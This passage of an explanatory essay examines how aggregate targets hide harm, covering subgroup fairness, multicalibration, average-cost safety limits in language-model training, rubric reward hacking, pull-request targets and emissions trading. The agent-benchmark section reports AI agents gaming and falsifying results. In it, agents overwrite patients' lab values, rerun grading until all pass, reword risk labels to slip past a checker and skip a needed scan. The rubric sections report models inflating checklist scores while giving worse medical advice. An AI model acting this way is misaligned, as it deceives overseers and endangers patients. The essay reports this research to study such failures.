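Their procedure for finding a fair classifier is a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor. The learner picks a classifier with low error. The auditor searches for the group that this classifier treats most unfairly, and the learner then picks another classifier, with a penalty for unfairness to that group. In each later round, the auditor examines the average of all the classifiers so far, and the learner takes account of every group the auditor has found. The final classifier decides each case by drawing one of these classifiers at random.

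In the example above, the auditor might first find that the classifier accepts too many black men. The learner could respond with the reverse rule, which accepts only white men and black women. A program that used each rule half the time would accept 50 per cent of every combination of race and sex. If race and sex were unrelated to who deserved acceptance, this program would be no less accurate than the first rule, although it would decide each case by a coin toss.

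Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness to a group by multiplying the group's size by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. In the example, each combination is a quarter of the population and has a gap of 50 percentage points, so its unfairness is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For false positive rates, which measure how often the classifier wrongly gives a positive result, they count only group members whose true answer is negative.

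The auditor has the harder task, which is to find a group that the classifier accepts more often than average. Knowing who is in such a group helps to predict the classifier's decisions, so finding one is about as hard as finding a rule that predicts those decisions slightly better than guessing. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can always do this in a reasonable time, even if group membership depends only on having several attributes at once. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, point out that nearly all work on correcting this kind of unfairness assumes an efficient auditor, though nobody knows of one that works in general. For some kinds of data, such as data that follow a bell curve, researchers have found efficient algorithms for the related learning problem.

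In practice, Kearns and colleagues used simple regression as the auditor. In their first experiment, they predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, treating 18 attributes, mostly about race, as protected. A program that labelled every community low-crime would have been wrong 30 per cent of the time. Their classifiers ranged from one with 12 per cent error and unfairness of 0.025 to one with 21 per cent error and no unfairness that the auditor could detect.

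In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) extended the test to four datasets. On the crime data, they reduced unfairness from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while error rose from 12 to 16 per cent. For a group making up a tenth of the population, that would shrink a gap of 26 percentage points in false positives to less than 5. They also trained classifiers to be fair only for each attribute separately. On three of the four datasets, these did much worse on subgroup fairness than the classifiers from the new procedure, so the problem occurs in real data too. On the fourth, which concerned law students, training for fairness on each attribute was almost enough to give subgroup fairness too.

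A weak auditor could make a classifier look fairer than it is. To check for this, the researchers treated only two attributes in the crime data as protected, the percentages of black and white residents, and checked 400 groups exhaustively. The first classifier wrongly flagged mostly white communities more often than mostly black ones. The bias had reversed by the seventh round, and the swings then became smaller. After 1,301 rounds, no group had unfairness above 0.0028, compared with 0.028 at the start.

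That check is reassuring for two attributes but provides less evidence about 18. On income data, the procedure had still not settled after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers also measured everything on the training data, so these results do not show how fair the classifiers would be to new people.

### Accurate predictions for many groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues independently proposed multicalibration, a requirement for programs that predict probabilities, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A program is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often events occur, so that rain falls on about 80 per cent of the days when it predicts an 80 per cent chance of rain. It is multicalibrated if this holds within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap.

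A lender might receive mortgage applications from 100 people in a poor community, 20 with a 90 per cent chance of repaying and 80 with a 10 per cent chance. On average, 26 would repay. A program that predicted a 26 per cent chance for everyone would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would turn down the 20 good borrowers. Multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each group in a chosen collection, rules this out if one of the groups consists of those 20, identified for instance by their savings and employment.

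Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest that a learner might produce such flat predictions because it can gain more by improving its predictions elsewhere. This would be neglect, since the learner would gain nothing from the poor predictions. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, would not be enough to prevent it in this community. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) defines multiaccuracy as requiring only that predictions be approximately right on average in each group, so a flat 26 per cent would pass unless the collection included the good borrowers as a separate group.

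Multicalibration does not require equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20 per cent in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are as good as anyone could expect, but on the sunny days the forecaster is far more pessimistic about the first city, which would be unfair under a rule that required equal treatment of sunny days.

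For the same reason, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any predictor can be corrected to be multicalibrated without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities. In the worst case, finding the corrections is as hard as auditing for gerrymandering.

The practical evidence is mixed. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Engineers list the features to protect, such as age and country, and the program looks for combinations where predictions are too high or too low. In 24 of 27 live tests, it outperformed a standard method that adjusts all predictions together. On another Meta system, it improved a common measure of overall prediction error for 88.7 per cent of more than 120 models. These are Meta's own results, and they mostly concern overall performance. By contrast,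 *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites an earlier finding that this kind of correction has limited effect on data in tables.

MCGrad also stops making corrections once they raise the average error on held-out data. This protects a company from making its model worse, but MCGrad can then skip a correction that would help a small group because it increases the error for everyone else.

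### Small groups, lower accuracy and levelling down

Dividing people into more groups leaves fewer in each. If a classifier's true false positive rate is 20 per cent, the rate measured in a group of 25 people has a standard error of 8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points in a group of 2,500. An auditor that searches thousands of small groups will, by chance, find some that look badly treated.

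Kearns and colleagues measure a group's unfairness by multiplying the gap between its false positive rate and the average by the group's share of the population. This hides harm to small groups. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, with a false positive rate 80 points above the average, has unfairness of only 0.008. A group ten times as large with a gap of 10 points scores higher, at 0.010. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes the same problem with a common measure of multicalibration, which can be small for a small group even when predictions for its members are far off.

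The number of examples needed depends more on the size of the smallest group than on the number of groups. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, going from 1,000 groups to 2,000 raises the number of examples by about 10 per cent, while halving the smallest group's share of the population multiplies it by 64. They then improve on this bound. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a minimum amount of data is required even when there are few groups.

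Group DRO partly compensates for small group sizes by adding to each group's loss a constant divided by the square root of the group's size. A group with one hundredth as many examples as another therefore gets an addition ten times as large. On the bird images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for. When the constant was too large, small groups did better but larger ones did worse.

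A rule that requires equality can do harm without helping anyone. Suppose a screening program detects 90 per cent of cases of a disease in one group and 70 per cent in another. Its designers could equalise the rates by making it miss more cases in the first group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down. It argues that equalising detection with the least loss of accuracy would usually mean detecting more cases in the second group and fewer in the first.

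An extreme way to satisfy the subgroup fairness rule is to label every community low-crime. The false positive rate is then zero everywhere, so the program is perfectly fair by that measure but useless. The learner avoids this solution only because it is also trained to reduce error.

Group DRO does not reward making the better-off group worse unless doing so helps the worst-off one, but it does not penalise it either. If the first group's detection rate fell from 90 to 70 per cent while the second's stayed at 70, the lowest rate would be unchanged. Designers could avoid this by setting a minimum detection rate for each group and reducing average error within those limits. Missing patients in the first group does not help meet these minimums, but someone has to decide what minimums are achievable and have enough cases in each group to check them.

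## Language models and agents scored on totals and averages

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward for the result of each action, so that it chooses actions with higher rewards more often. Developers train language models this way, and they often calculate rewards and safety limits as totals or averages. Some of these models met an average safety limit while giving many unsafe answers, and others scored more points on medical checklists while giving worse advice. AI agents given a performance target sometimes shifted harm to where the target did not count it, but more of the documented cases involve falsified data.

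### Safe on average

Developers often train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. The first score is the reward, R, and the second is the cost, C. A cost of zero or less counts as safe. The usual safety constraint applies to the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and E is the average over all prompts and answers. Developers normally also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

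Suppose a model answers ten prompts. Nine answers are over-cautious, with a cost of −1 each, and one is harmful, with a cost of +9. The average cost is 0, so the model meets the limit.

Training can even favour this result. Suppose an ordinary safe answer has a harm score of 0 and earns 5 points for helpfulness, while an over-cautious one earns 4. A harmful answer earns 15 because it gives a user the dangerous instructions he asked for. Ten ordinary answers earn 50 points, but nine over-cautious answers and one harmful one earn 9 × 4 + 15 = 51, with the same average harm score.

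Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, counts negative costs as zero. In the example, this raises the average from 0 to 0.9, because the nine cautious answers no longer offset the harmful one. Since no counted cost can be negative, limiting the new average to zero requires every answer to have a cost of zero or less.

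During training, RePO sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It adjusts the model to make safe answers more helpful, without rewarding extra caution. For unsafe answers, it weighs helpfulness against a penalty based on how unsafe they are. The penalty's weight grows, up to a cap, while the model keeps producing unsafe answers.

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models against SafeRLHF and SACPO, two earlier methods that limit the average. The last column gives GPT-4's judgement, mostly on a different set of prompts.

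| Model and training | Average cost | Per cent within the limit | Per cent safe, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
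| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

The Llama model trained with SafeRLHF easily met the limit on average cost, but 23 per cent of its answers exceeded it. RePO did better on Llama, but it also reached a much lower average cost, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger push towards safety in general. The Alpaca results are a fairer test of the limit itself because the two methods had similar average costs there. RePO left 4 per cent of Alpaca's answers over the limit, compared with 9 per cent for SafeRLHF. RePO also made both models slightly more helpful by the reward model's scores, while SafeRLHF made both less helpful.

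In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that met the average limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training with a limit for each prompt reduced the number of unsafe answers.

These results depend on the cost model, which scored answers both in training and for the middle two columns. GPT-4 also ranked RePO first, but rated about 30 per cent of its answers unsafe. A limit for each prompt will not catch a harmful answer if the cost model scores it at −0.5.

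### Separate averages and the worst outcomes

Developers can also set a separate limit for each kind of harm. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) extends its method, SACPO, to several safety scores, each with its own threshold. A model could then no longer make up for leaking private data by being extra careful about violence. But each limit still applies to an average, so nine cautious answers about violence could offset one dangerous one.

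Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst answers, a measure financial analysts call conditional value at risk. For the ten prompts above, the result depends on how many answers count as the worst.

| Share of answers counted | Average cost of those answers |
|---|---|
| Worst 10 per cent | 9 |
| Worst 20 per cent | 4 |
| Worst 50 per cent | 1 |
| All | 0 |

A limit of zero on any of the first three would rule out this set of answers. With more prompts, though, answers with negative costs can again offset one with a high cost. Among 1,000 answers, the worst tenth contains 100, which would meet the limit if one had a cost of +99 and the other 99 each had a cost of −1.

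Developers can reduce this risk by counting a smaller share, but they then have less data to train on. The worst 1 per cent of 1,000 answers is only ten, and a different sample of prompts might give a very different average. Unlike worst-group training, this approach does not require anyone to label groups in advance.

### Cheap points on a checklist

The reward can also hide trade-offs. No program can check most medical advice or essays, so developers write a rubric, a checklist of criteria that are each worth some points. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is normally the points earned divided by the points available. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes such scores as a compression of what people want, in which very different answers can receive the same reward.

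Suppose a rubric for the prompt "My baby has a fever" has ten criteria worth one point each. One is deciding correctly whether the baby needs urgent care, and the other nine include easy items such as a reminder about fluids. An answer that gets the decision wrong but meets the other nine criteria scores 90 per cent, while one that gets it right but meets only four others scores 50 per cent. A model that often gets the decision wrong can raise its score more easily by adding reminders than by learning to decide correctly.

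*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics and scored its answers to test questions in two ways. Coverage was the score on a detailed rubric for each question, similar to the training rubrics. Appropriateness was the score on criteria written by practising clinicians and kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model applied both sets of criteria, so no clinician judged the answers.

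| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups of criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by about five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote answers four times as long. Its reply about the baby's fever ran to nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Two language models, one of which had also applied the criteria, compared the medical answers without seeing any rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answers in about 66 per cent of pairs, and the other in about 94 per cent.

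The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The harm appeared in only some fields. Judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing and tended to prefer its dialogue. In science, one judge nearly always preferred the trained model and the other nearly always preferred the untrained one.

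### Adding up the criteria or leaving some out

The same researchers tried sorting each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and giving points for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. Suppose a group contains three criteria worth one point each. The model meets two of them 90 per cent of the time and the third, harder one 30 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Under a sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 points on average. Under grouping, the same increase adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.24 points for the hard criterion and 3 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.08 for an easy one, so improving on the hard criterion earns three times as much.

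They also gave each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care. The full method recovered about 38 per cent of the lost appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third. Asking the judge for one overall score on the whole list recovered nearly 40 per cent, but shortening the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost nothing. Adding up separate criteria therefore seems to cause a substantial part of the loss, though more than half of the loss remained under every version.

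A simpler method was to fine-tune the model on example answers from the same data, without reinforcement learning. This gave about the same coverage as grouping and did not cause the fall in appropriateness, but it lowered the model's score on multiple-choice medical questions from 65.2 to 59.5.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar reversal and put more weight on what the rubrics left out. Even when training used a strong judge, evaluators with the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model improved mainly on criteria that required an answer to contain something, but its factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined.

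The two explanations are compatible. A rubric omits an attribute if it does not penalise false or irrelevant claims, so an answer can gain points by adding more claims. The rubric also sets the wrong exchange rate if a crucial decision and a minor reminder are worth one point each, because an answer can then replace the decision with the reminder and keep the same score. Grouping helps with the second problem, but the judge still needs a criterion or an overall impression to notice false or irrelevant claims.

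### What a point is worth

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that when every criterion has equal weight, several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria reward the same property repeatedly. In its example, an answer that explains both the benefits and drawbacks of longer opening hours loses to a less informative one whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

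A judge can also distort the exchange rate between criteria when it scores each one from 0 to 1 instead of answering yes or no. Suppose it typically gives 0.9 when an answer meets the first criterion and 0.1 when it does not, but 0.6 and 0.4 for the second. The judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones on both criteria, but meeting the first adds 0.8 to the total and meeting the second adds only 0.2. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies how criteria with equal weights contribute unequal gains in this way.

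One remedy is to fix the weight of each category before dividing it among criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well agents build financial spreadsheets, does this with 129 criteria. Adding more small checks to a category makes each worth less and leaves the category's share unchanged. When all the criteria apply, their weights range from 0.08 per cent for using the right file type to 10.36 per cent for the accuracy of the final calculation. An agent can still offset a low score in one category with a high score in another, but not by passing many small checks in a category with little weight.

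A stricter remedy is to give an answer no points unless it meets the essential criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Extra details cannot compensate for a missed emergency. But if all of a model's answers fail an essential criterion, they all score zero, and the reward no longer distinguishes better answers from worse ones. Someone also has to decide which criteria are essential.

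Some evidence suggests that the choice of formula matters little. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared different ways of combining the same judge's decisions on the same criteria. None gave a consistent improvement, and the design of the criteria mattered more. But the study used rubrics to evaluate answers, not to train a model. The formula may matter much more in training, where a model has hundreds of steps to learn which points are easiest to earn.

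There is weak evidence that training on sums neglects hard criteria in particular. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) divided the criteria in each of two subjects, medicine and science, into four bands by how often the untrained model failed them. A reward based on a statistical method from educational testing beat ordinary training by 2.8 to 5.6 points in every band except the easiest band in one subject. The evidence is weak because the new reward also did better on the easiest criteria in the other subject.

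### Points for criteria the answer did not meet

A model can also score well because the judge makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that a model was newly credited with meeting during training, and checked those credits with three stronger judges. When a weak judge was used for training, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. One common mistake was giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

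*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that gained points by including statements that they were correct. The researchers told the judge not to reward such statements and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as satisfied, and the scores fell. This is closer to falsification than to redistribution, because the answers had not met the criteria. Better checking helps here, but not with the fever rubric, where the model actually earns nine points out of ten.

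*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the list the model is trained on keeps changing. This may make it harder for the model to learn a particular judge's weaknesses. It does less to stop the model from trading hard criteria for easy ones, because when all criteria have equal weight and an equal chance of being left out, an easy one still adds as much to the score on average as a hard one.

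### Agents with a figure to reach

An agent here is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as running commands and editing files. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents behave when honest work will not reach a performance target. Each of its 40 scenarios has a simulated set of files and tools, and nearly half are in healthcare and drug trials. The agent's instructions include both a task with a target and ethical, legal or safety rules.

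In one version of each scenario, the user says that the agent must ensure the result. In the other, the user only explains what depends on that result. A panel of four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and Li and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as a violation.

In the revised version of May 2026, violation rates for 12 models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and most were at least 25 per cent. Of the 473 comparable pairs of runs, 109 had violations under both wordings, 50 only when the agent was told to ensure the result, and 30 only under the softer wording. An explicit order therefore made violations somewhat more likely, but agents also broke the rules without one.

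Many of the cases described in detail involve falsification. In one, an agent running on Minimax-M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The agent decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' laboratory results were typing errors and overwrote them with values that met the eligibility limit. The recruitment figure was false, and in a real trial the invitations could also have put unsuitable patients at risk.

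Other cases are closer to relabelling. An agent reviewing contracts found that a checking program rejected reports containing phrases such as "high risk", so it wrote "elevated concern" instead. Another agent had to report that at least 85 per cent of students had passed an assessment. The true figure was 71 per cent, and the agent reran the grading program with different pass marks until the result was 100 per cent.

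The clearest case of redistribution was a diagnostic scenario. A patient had severe abdominal pain, nausea and fever, and the agent needed a good cost-efficiency score, which meant spending no more than $500 on tests. Qwen3.6-27B ordered $450 of laboratory tests but no CT scan. The cost figure was accurate, but the agent met the target by shifting risk to the patient. A larger model in the same family ordered the scan, accepted the bad score and explained why. Across all 12 models, 62.5 per cent of runs in this scenario counted as violations.

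Li and colleagues do not count redistribution and falsification separately, so their results don't show how common each was. The setting probably encourages falsification. An agent that can rewrite a data file with one command can reach its target more easily than a headteacher can, and an agent that only grades assessments cannot raise scores by teaching the students.

When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, the 11 models that had broken the rules identified between 61 and 96 per cent of their violations as unethical, so the violations did not usually come from failing to recognise the problem. Context also made a large difference. Agents broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal with a similar statistical task.

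These figures do not show how often agents misbehave at work, because Li and colleagues designed the scenarios as stress tests. No human checked the judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.7 had no recorded failures, but its failure rate across similar scenarios could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

The accuracy of an automatic judge is an average that can hide the more serious mistakes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that passing a failed agent is worse than failing a successful one, because the first mistake can put a broken agent into use. On one test, their new rubric reduced the share of failed runs that a judge passed from 17.3 to 11.5 per cent, but this was a difference of only three runs. The overall difference in accuracy between the judges was not statistically significant.

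### A target of twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

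The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase may have had causes other than AI use. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same months, He et al. estimate that AI use raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

The target did not count reviewing, which changed a great deal over the same period.

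| Review of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Per cent reviewed by a person | 89 | 68 |
| Per cent with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39 | about 21 |
| Per cent reviewed by an AI program | about 19 | about 84 |

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310. On these figures, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with written comments rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers did more detailed work in total, but it covered a much smaller share of the pull requests.

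He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had gamed the target and found little. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, and rose only as each developer began using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Human review fell partly because the company itself began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

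It is also unclear whether the change did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures would miss many defects, especially those that appear months later, and they do not show whether engineers still understand the code. The target also did not count the cost of the tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

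A separate dataset suggests the decline in review may be concentrated among certain users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of those without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a small number of prolific contributors probably accounted for most of it.

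## Where the cases differ and which repairs work

The agents behind the targets in this table ranged from national governments to training programs with no intentions at all.

| Case | Total or average | Left open | Who shifted what | Fault | Deliberate? | What replaced or joined the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic whaling | Catch in blue whale units | Species | Fleets moved from blue to fin to sei whales | Wrong exchange rate | No, crews took the most valuable whale they found | Limits by species, then by stock, then zero |
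| Soviet factories | Tonnes, items or roubles | Which goods | Managers chose heavy, small or costly goods | Wrong exchange rate, omitted attribute | Often | Sales and profitability |
| Soviet whaling | Tonnes of whale | Age, sex and species | Crews killed undersized and protected whales | Omitted attribute | Yes | Foreign observers |
| School pass rates | Share of pupils above a line | Which pupils | Some teachers moved help to pupils near the line | Hidden distribution | In some schools | Subgroup rates, then growth measures |
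| Protected areas | Percentage of land and sea | Location | Governments chose steep, remote land | Wrong exchange rate, omitted attribute | Sometimes, but mostly to save money | A higher percentage with similar conditions |
| Chinese farmland | Hectares | Location and fertility | Local governments replaced good fields with poor ones | Wrong exchange rate, omitted attribute | Sometimes | Rules on quality |
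| Image classifiers | Average error | Whose cases go wrong | Training moved errors to rare groups | Hidden distribution | No | Training on the worst group |
| Safety of language models | Average cost | Which answers | Training let cautious answers offset harmful ones | Hidden distribution | No | A limit for each prompt |
| Medical checklists | Sum of points | Which criteria | Training favoured easy details over crucial advice | Wrong exchange rate, omitted attribute | No | Grouped and essential criteria |
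| Software company | Merged pull requests | Review | The company moved review from people to AI | Omitted attribute | Little sign of gaming | Nothing yet |

Intent is a poor guide to how much damage an aggregate quota or target does. Whaling crews wanted oil and wages, and nearly wiped out the blue whale without setting out to defeat the limit. Many American teachers had a clear motive to neglect their weakest pupils, but in most places researchers studied, they seem not to have. A repair that only catches deliberate cheating will therefore miss much of the harm.

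How hard the agent pushes and whether anything else restrains it matter more. Teachers usually care about pupils who do not affect the pass rate, and parents can complain. The program that trained a model on medical checklists had no such restraint, and it raised the model's checklist points while halving its score for appropriate advice.

The cases also differ in how easily the damage can be undone. Engineers who find that a classifier fails on rare photographs can retrain and retest it, so they can work by trial and error, whereas a government that discovers the wrong exchange rate after 26 whaling seasons cannot bring back the whales already killed.

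### Emission permits, where redistribution is the point

Under a tradable emission limit, a regulator caps the total that a group of plants may emit and issues permits for that amount. Plant owners can buy and sell the permits, so trading determines where the cuts happen.

Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the regulator wants a total of 140. Plant A can cut its emissions for 10 units of money per tonne, and plant B for 40. If each has to cut 30 tonnes, they spend 300 + 1,200 = 1,500. If they can trade permits, A cuts all 60 tonnes for 600. At a permit price of 25, B pays A 750 for 30 permits instead of spending 1,200 on its own cuts. A spends an extra 300 on cuts to free those permits, so each plant ends up 450 better off.

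Trading changes where carbon dioxide is emitted, but winds spread the gas around the world long before natural processes remove it. A tonne from B therefore does the same harm to the climate as a tonne from A, and the total still measures what the regulator cares about.

A tonne of carbon credit must represent a real cut in emissions. Manheim cites a study of international carbon credits which found that some were worthless, partly because projects could generate them almost for free. A country that bought such a credit could emit another tonne even though nobody else had cut one.

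Soot and nitrogen oxides are different because they do most of their harm near the source. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide comes with a kilogram of soot, and 1,000 people live downwind of plant A and 20,000 downwind of plant B. A rough measure of exposure is each plant's soot multiplied by the number of people downwind, added across the two plants. Exposure is 2.1 million before the cap. Equal cuts lower it to 1.47 million, but trading lowers it only to 2.04 million because B's emissions stay the same. If the two populations are swapped, trading lowers exposure to 0.9 million, which is less than under equal cuts.

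Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice*, argue that emissions trading can widen or narrow the gap in pollution between poor and rich neighbourhoods, depending on which plants are cheap to clean up, who lives downwind and what rules the market replaces. Researchers rarely know each plant's cost of cutting emissions, so they have to measure the result afterwards.

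### Who got the cleaner air

Los Angeles began trading permits for nitrogen oxides in 1994, under the RECLAIM programme. It replaced more than 40 rules on how plants had to control their pollution, and initially covered 392 facilities. The regulator issued too many permits at first, so the cap did little to limit emissions until about 1999.

Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom*, compared these facilities with similar ones elsewhere in California that still had to follow conventional rules. By 2004–05, emissions at the RECLAIM facilities were on average about 20 per cent lower than expected from this comparison. The size of the cut was not significantly related to a neighbourhood's income or share of black and Hispanic residents.

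A few neighbourhoods probably got more pollution than they would have under the old rules. Their residents were slightly richer and slightly more likely to be white than average. But Fowlie and colleagues assigned pollution to neighbourhoods by their distance from each plant and ignored the wind. Later work that modelled the wind found that pollution fell more in richer areas than in poorer ones with a similar racial make-up.

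California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, has caused a longer argument. Its cap covers greenhouse gases, but the plants that emit them also emit soot and nitrogen oxides. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng compared industrial plants in the market with plants outside it, and used a model of air movement to trace where the pollution went. They estimate that from 2012 to 2017 the market lowered greenhouse gas emissions by 9 per cent a year and emissions of three local pollutants by 3 to 5 per cent a year. The gap in exposure between disadvantaged areas and the rest narrowed by 6 to 10 per cent a year, although it widened in a few disadvantaged parts of Los Angeles County.

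The main sample covers only 5 per cent of the state's reported greenhouse emissions. It excludes refineries and power stations because other climate rules also applied to them, which made it hard to isolate the market's effect.

Ash and Pastor (2023), in *Not So Clear*, object that the method assumes every plant in the market cut its emissions by the same percentage. Suppose a poor area receives 100 units of pollution and a rich one 60. If a researcher finds an average cut of 5 per cent and applies it to both, the estimated gap shrinks from 40 units to 38. But if the plant near the rich area made the whole cut of 8 units, the average would be the same and the gap would grow to 48. Neither the researcher nor the regulator can tell from the average which of these happened.

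Hernandez-Cortes and Meng allowed the effect to vary with plant size, and the result barely changed. Ash and Pastor reply that plant size is a poor predictor of who lives nearby. Ash and Pastor also found problems in the data. When they used the list of covered plants that state officials had confirmed, the estimated fall in greenhouse gases shrank by more than four-fifths, and neither that fall nor the change in any local pollutant was statistically significant.

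The critics' earlier studies have a different weakness. In *The Importance of Causality and Pollution Dispersal in Quantifying Pollution Disparity Consequences*, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2022) point out that those studies looked only at plants inside the market, which makes it hard to separate the market's effect from other changes.

Sheriff (2024), in *California's GHG Cap-and-Trade Program and the Equity of Air Toxic Releases*, tested the disputed point more directly by identifying who lived downwind of each plant. The market did not cause plants upwind of minority communities to release more toxic pollution, and those communities' exposure to it fell relative to other people's. OEHHA, the state's environmental health office, reports in *Benefits and Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Limits on Disadvantaged Communities* that disadvantaged communities gained most from lower emissions by trucks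 and covered plants, though a wide gap remains.

On balance, the evidence suggests that neither market moved pollution towards poor or minority neighbourhoods on a large scale, but it is much weaker for individual neighbourhoods. Researchers on both sides agree that nothing in the carbon market's rules would prevent such a shift in future, according to Resources' *California's Cap and Trade Program and Improvements in Local Air Quality*.

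### Are the units interchangeable?

These markets suggest a test for any total. If every swap the agent might make between units that the target counts as equal leaves the purpose equally well served, the total is harmless, and the agent can be left to find the cheapest mix.

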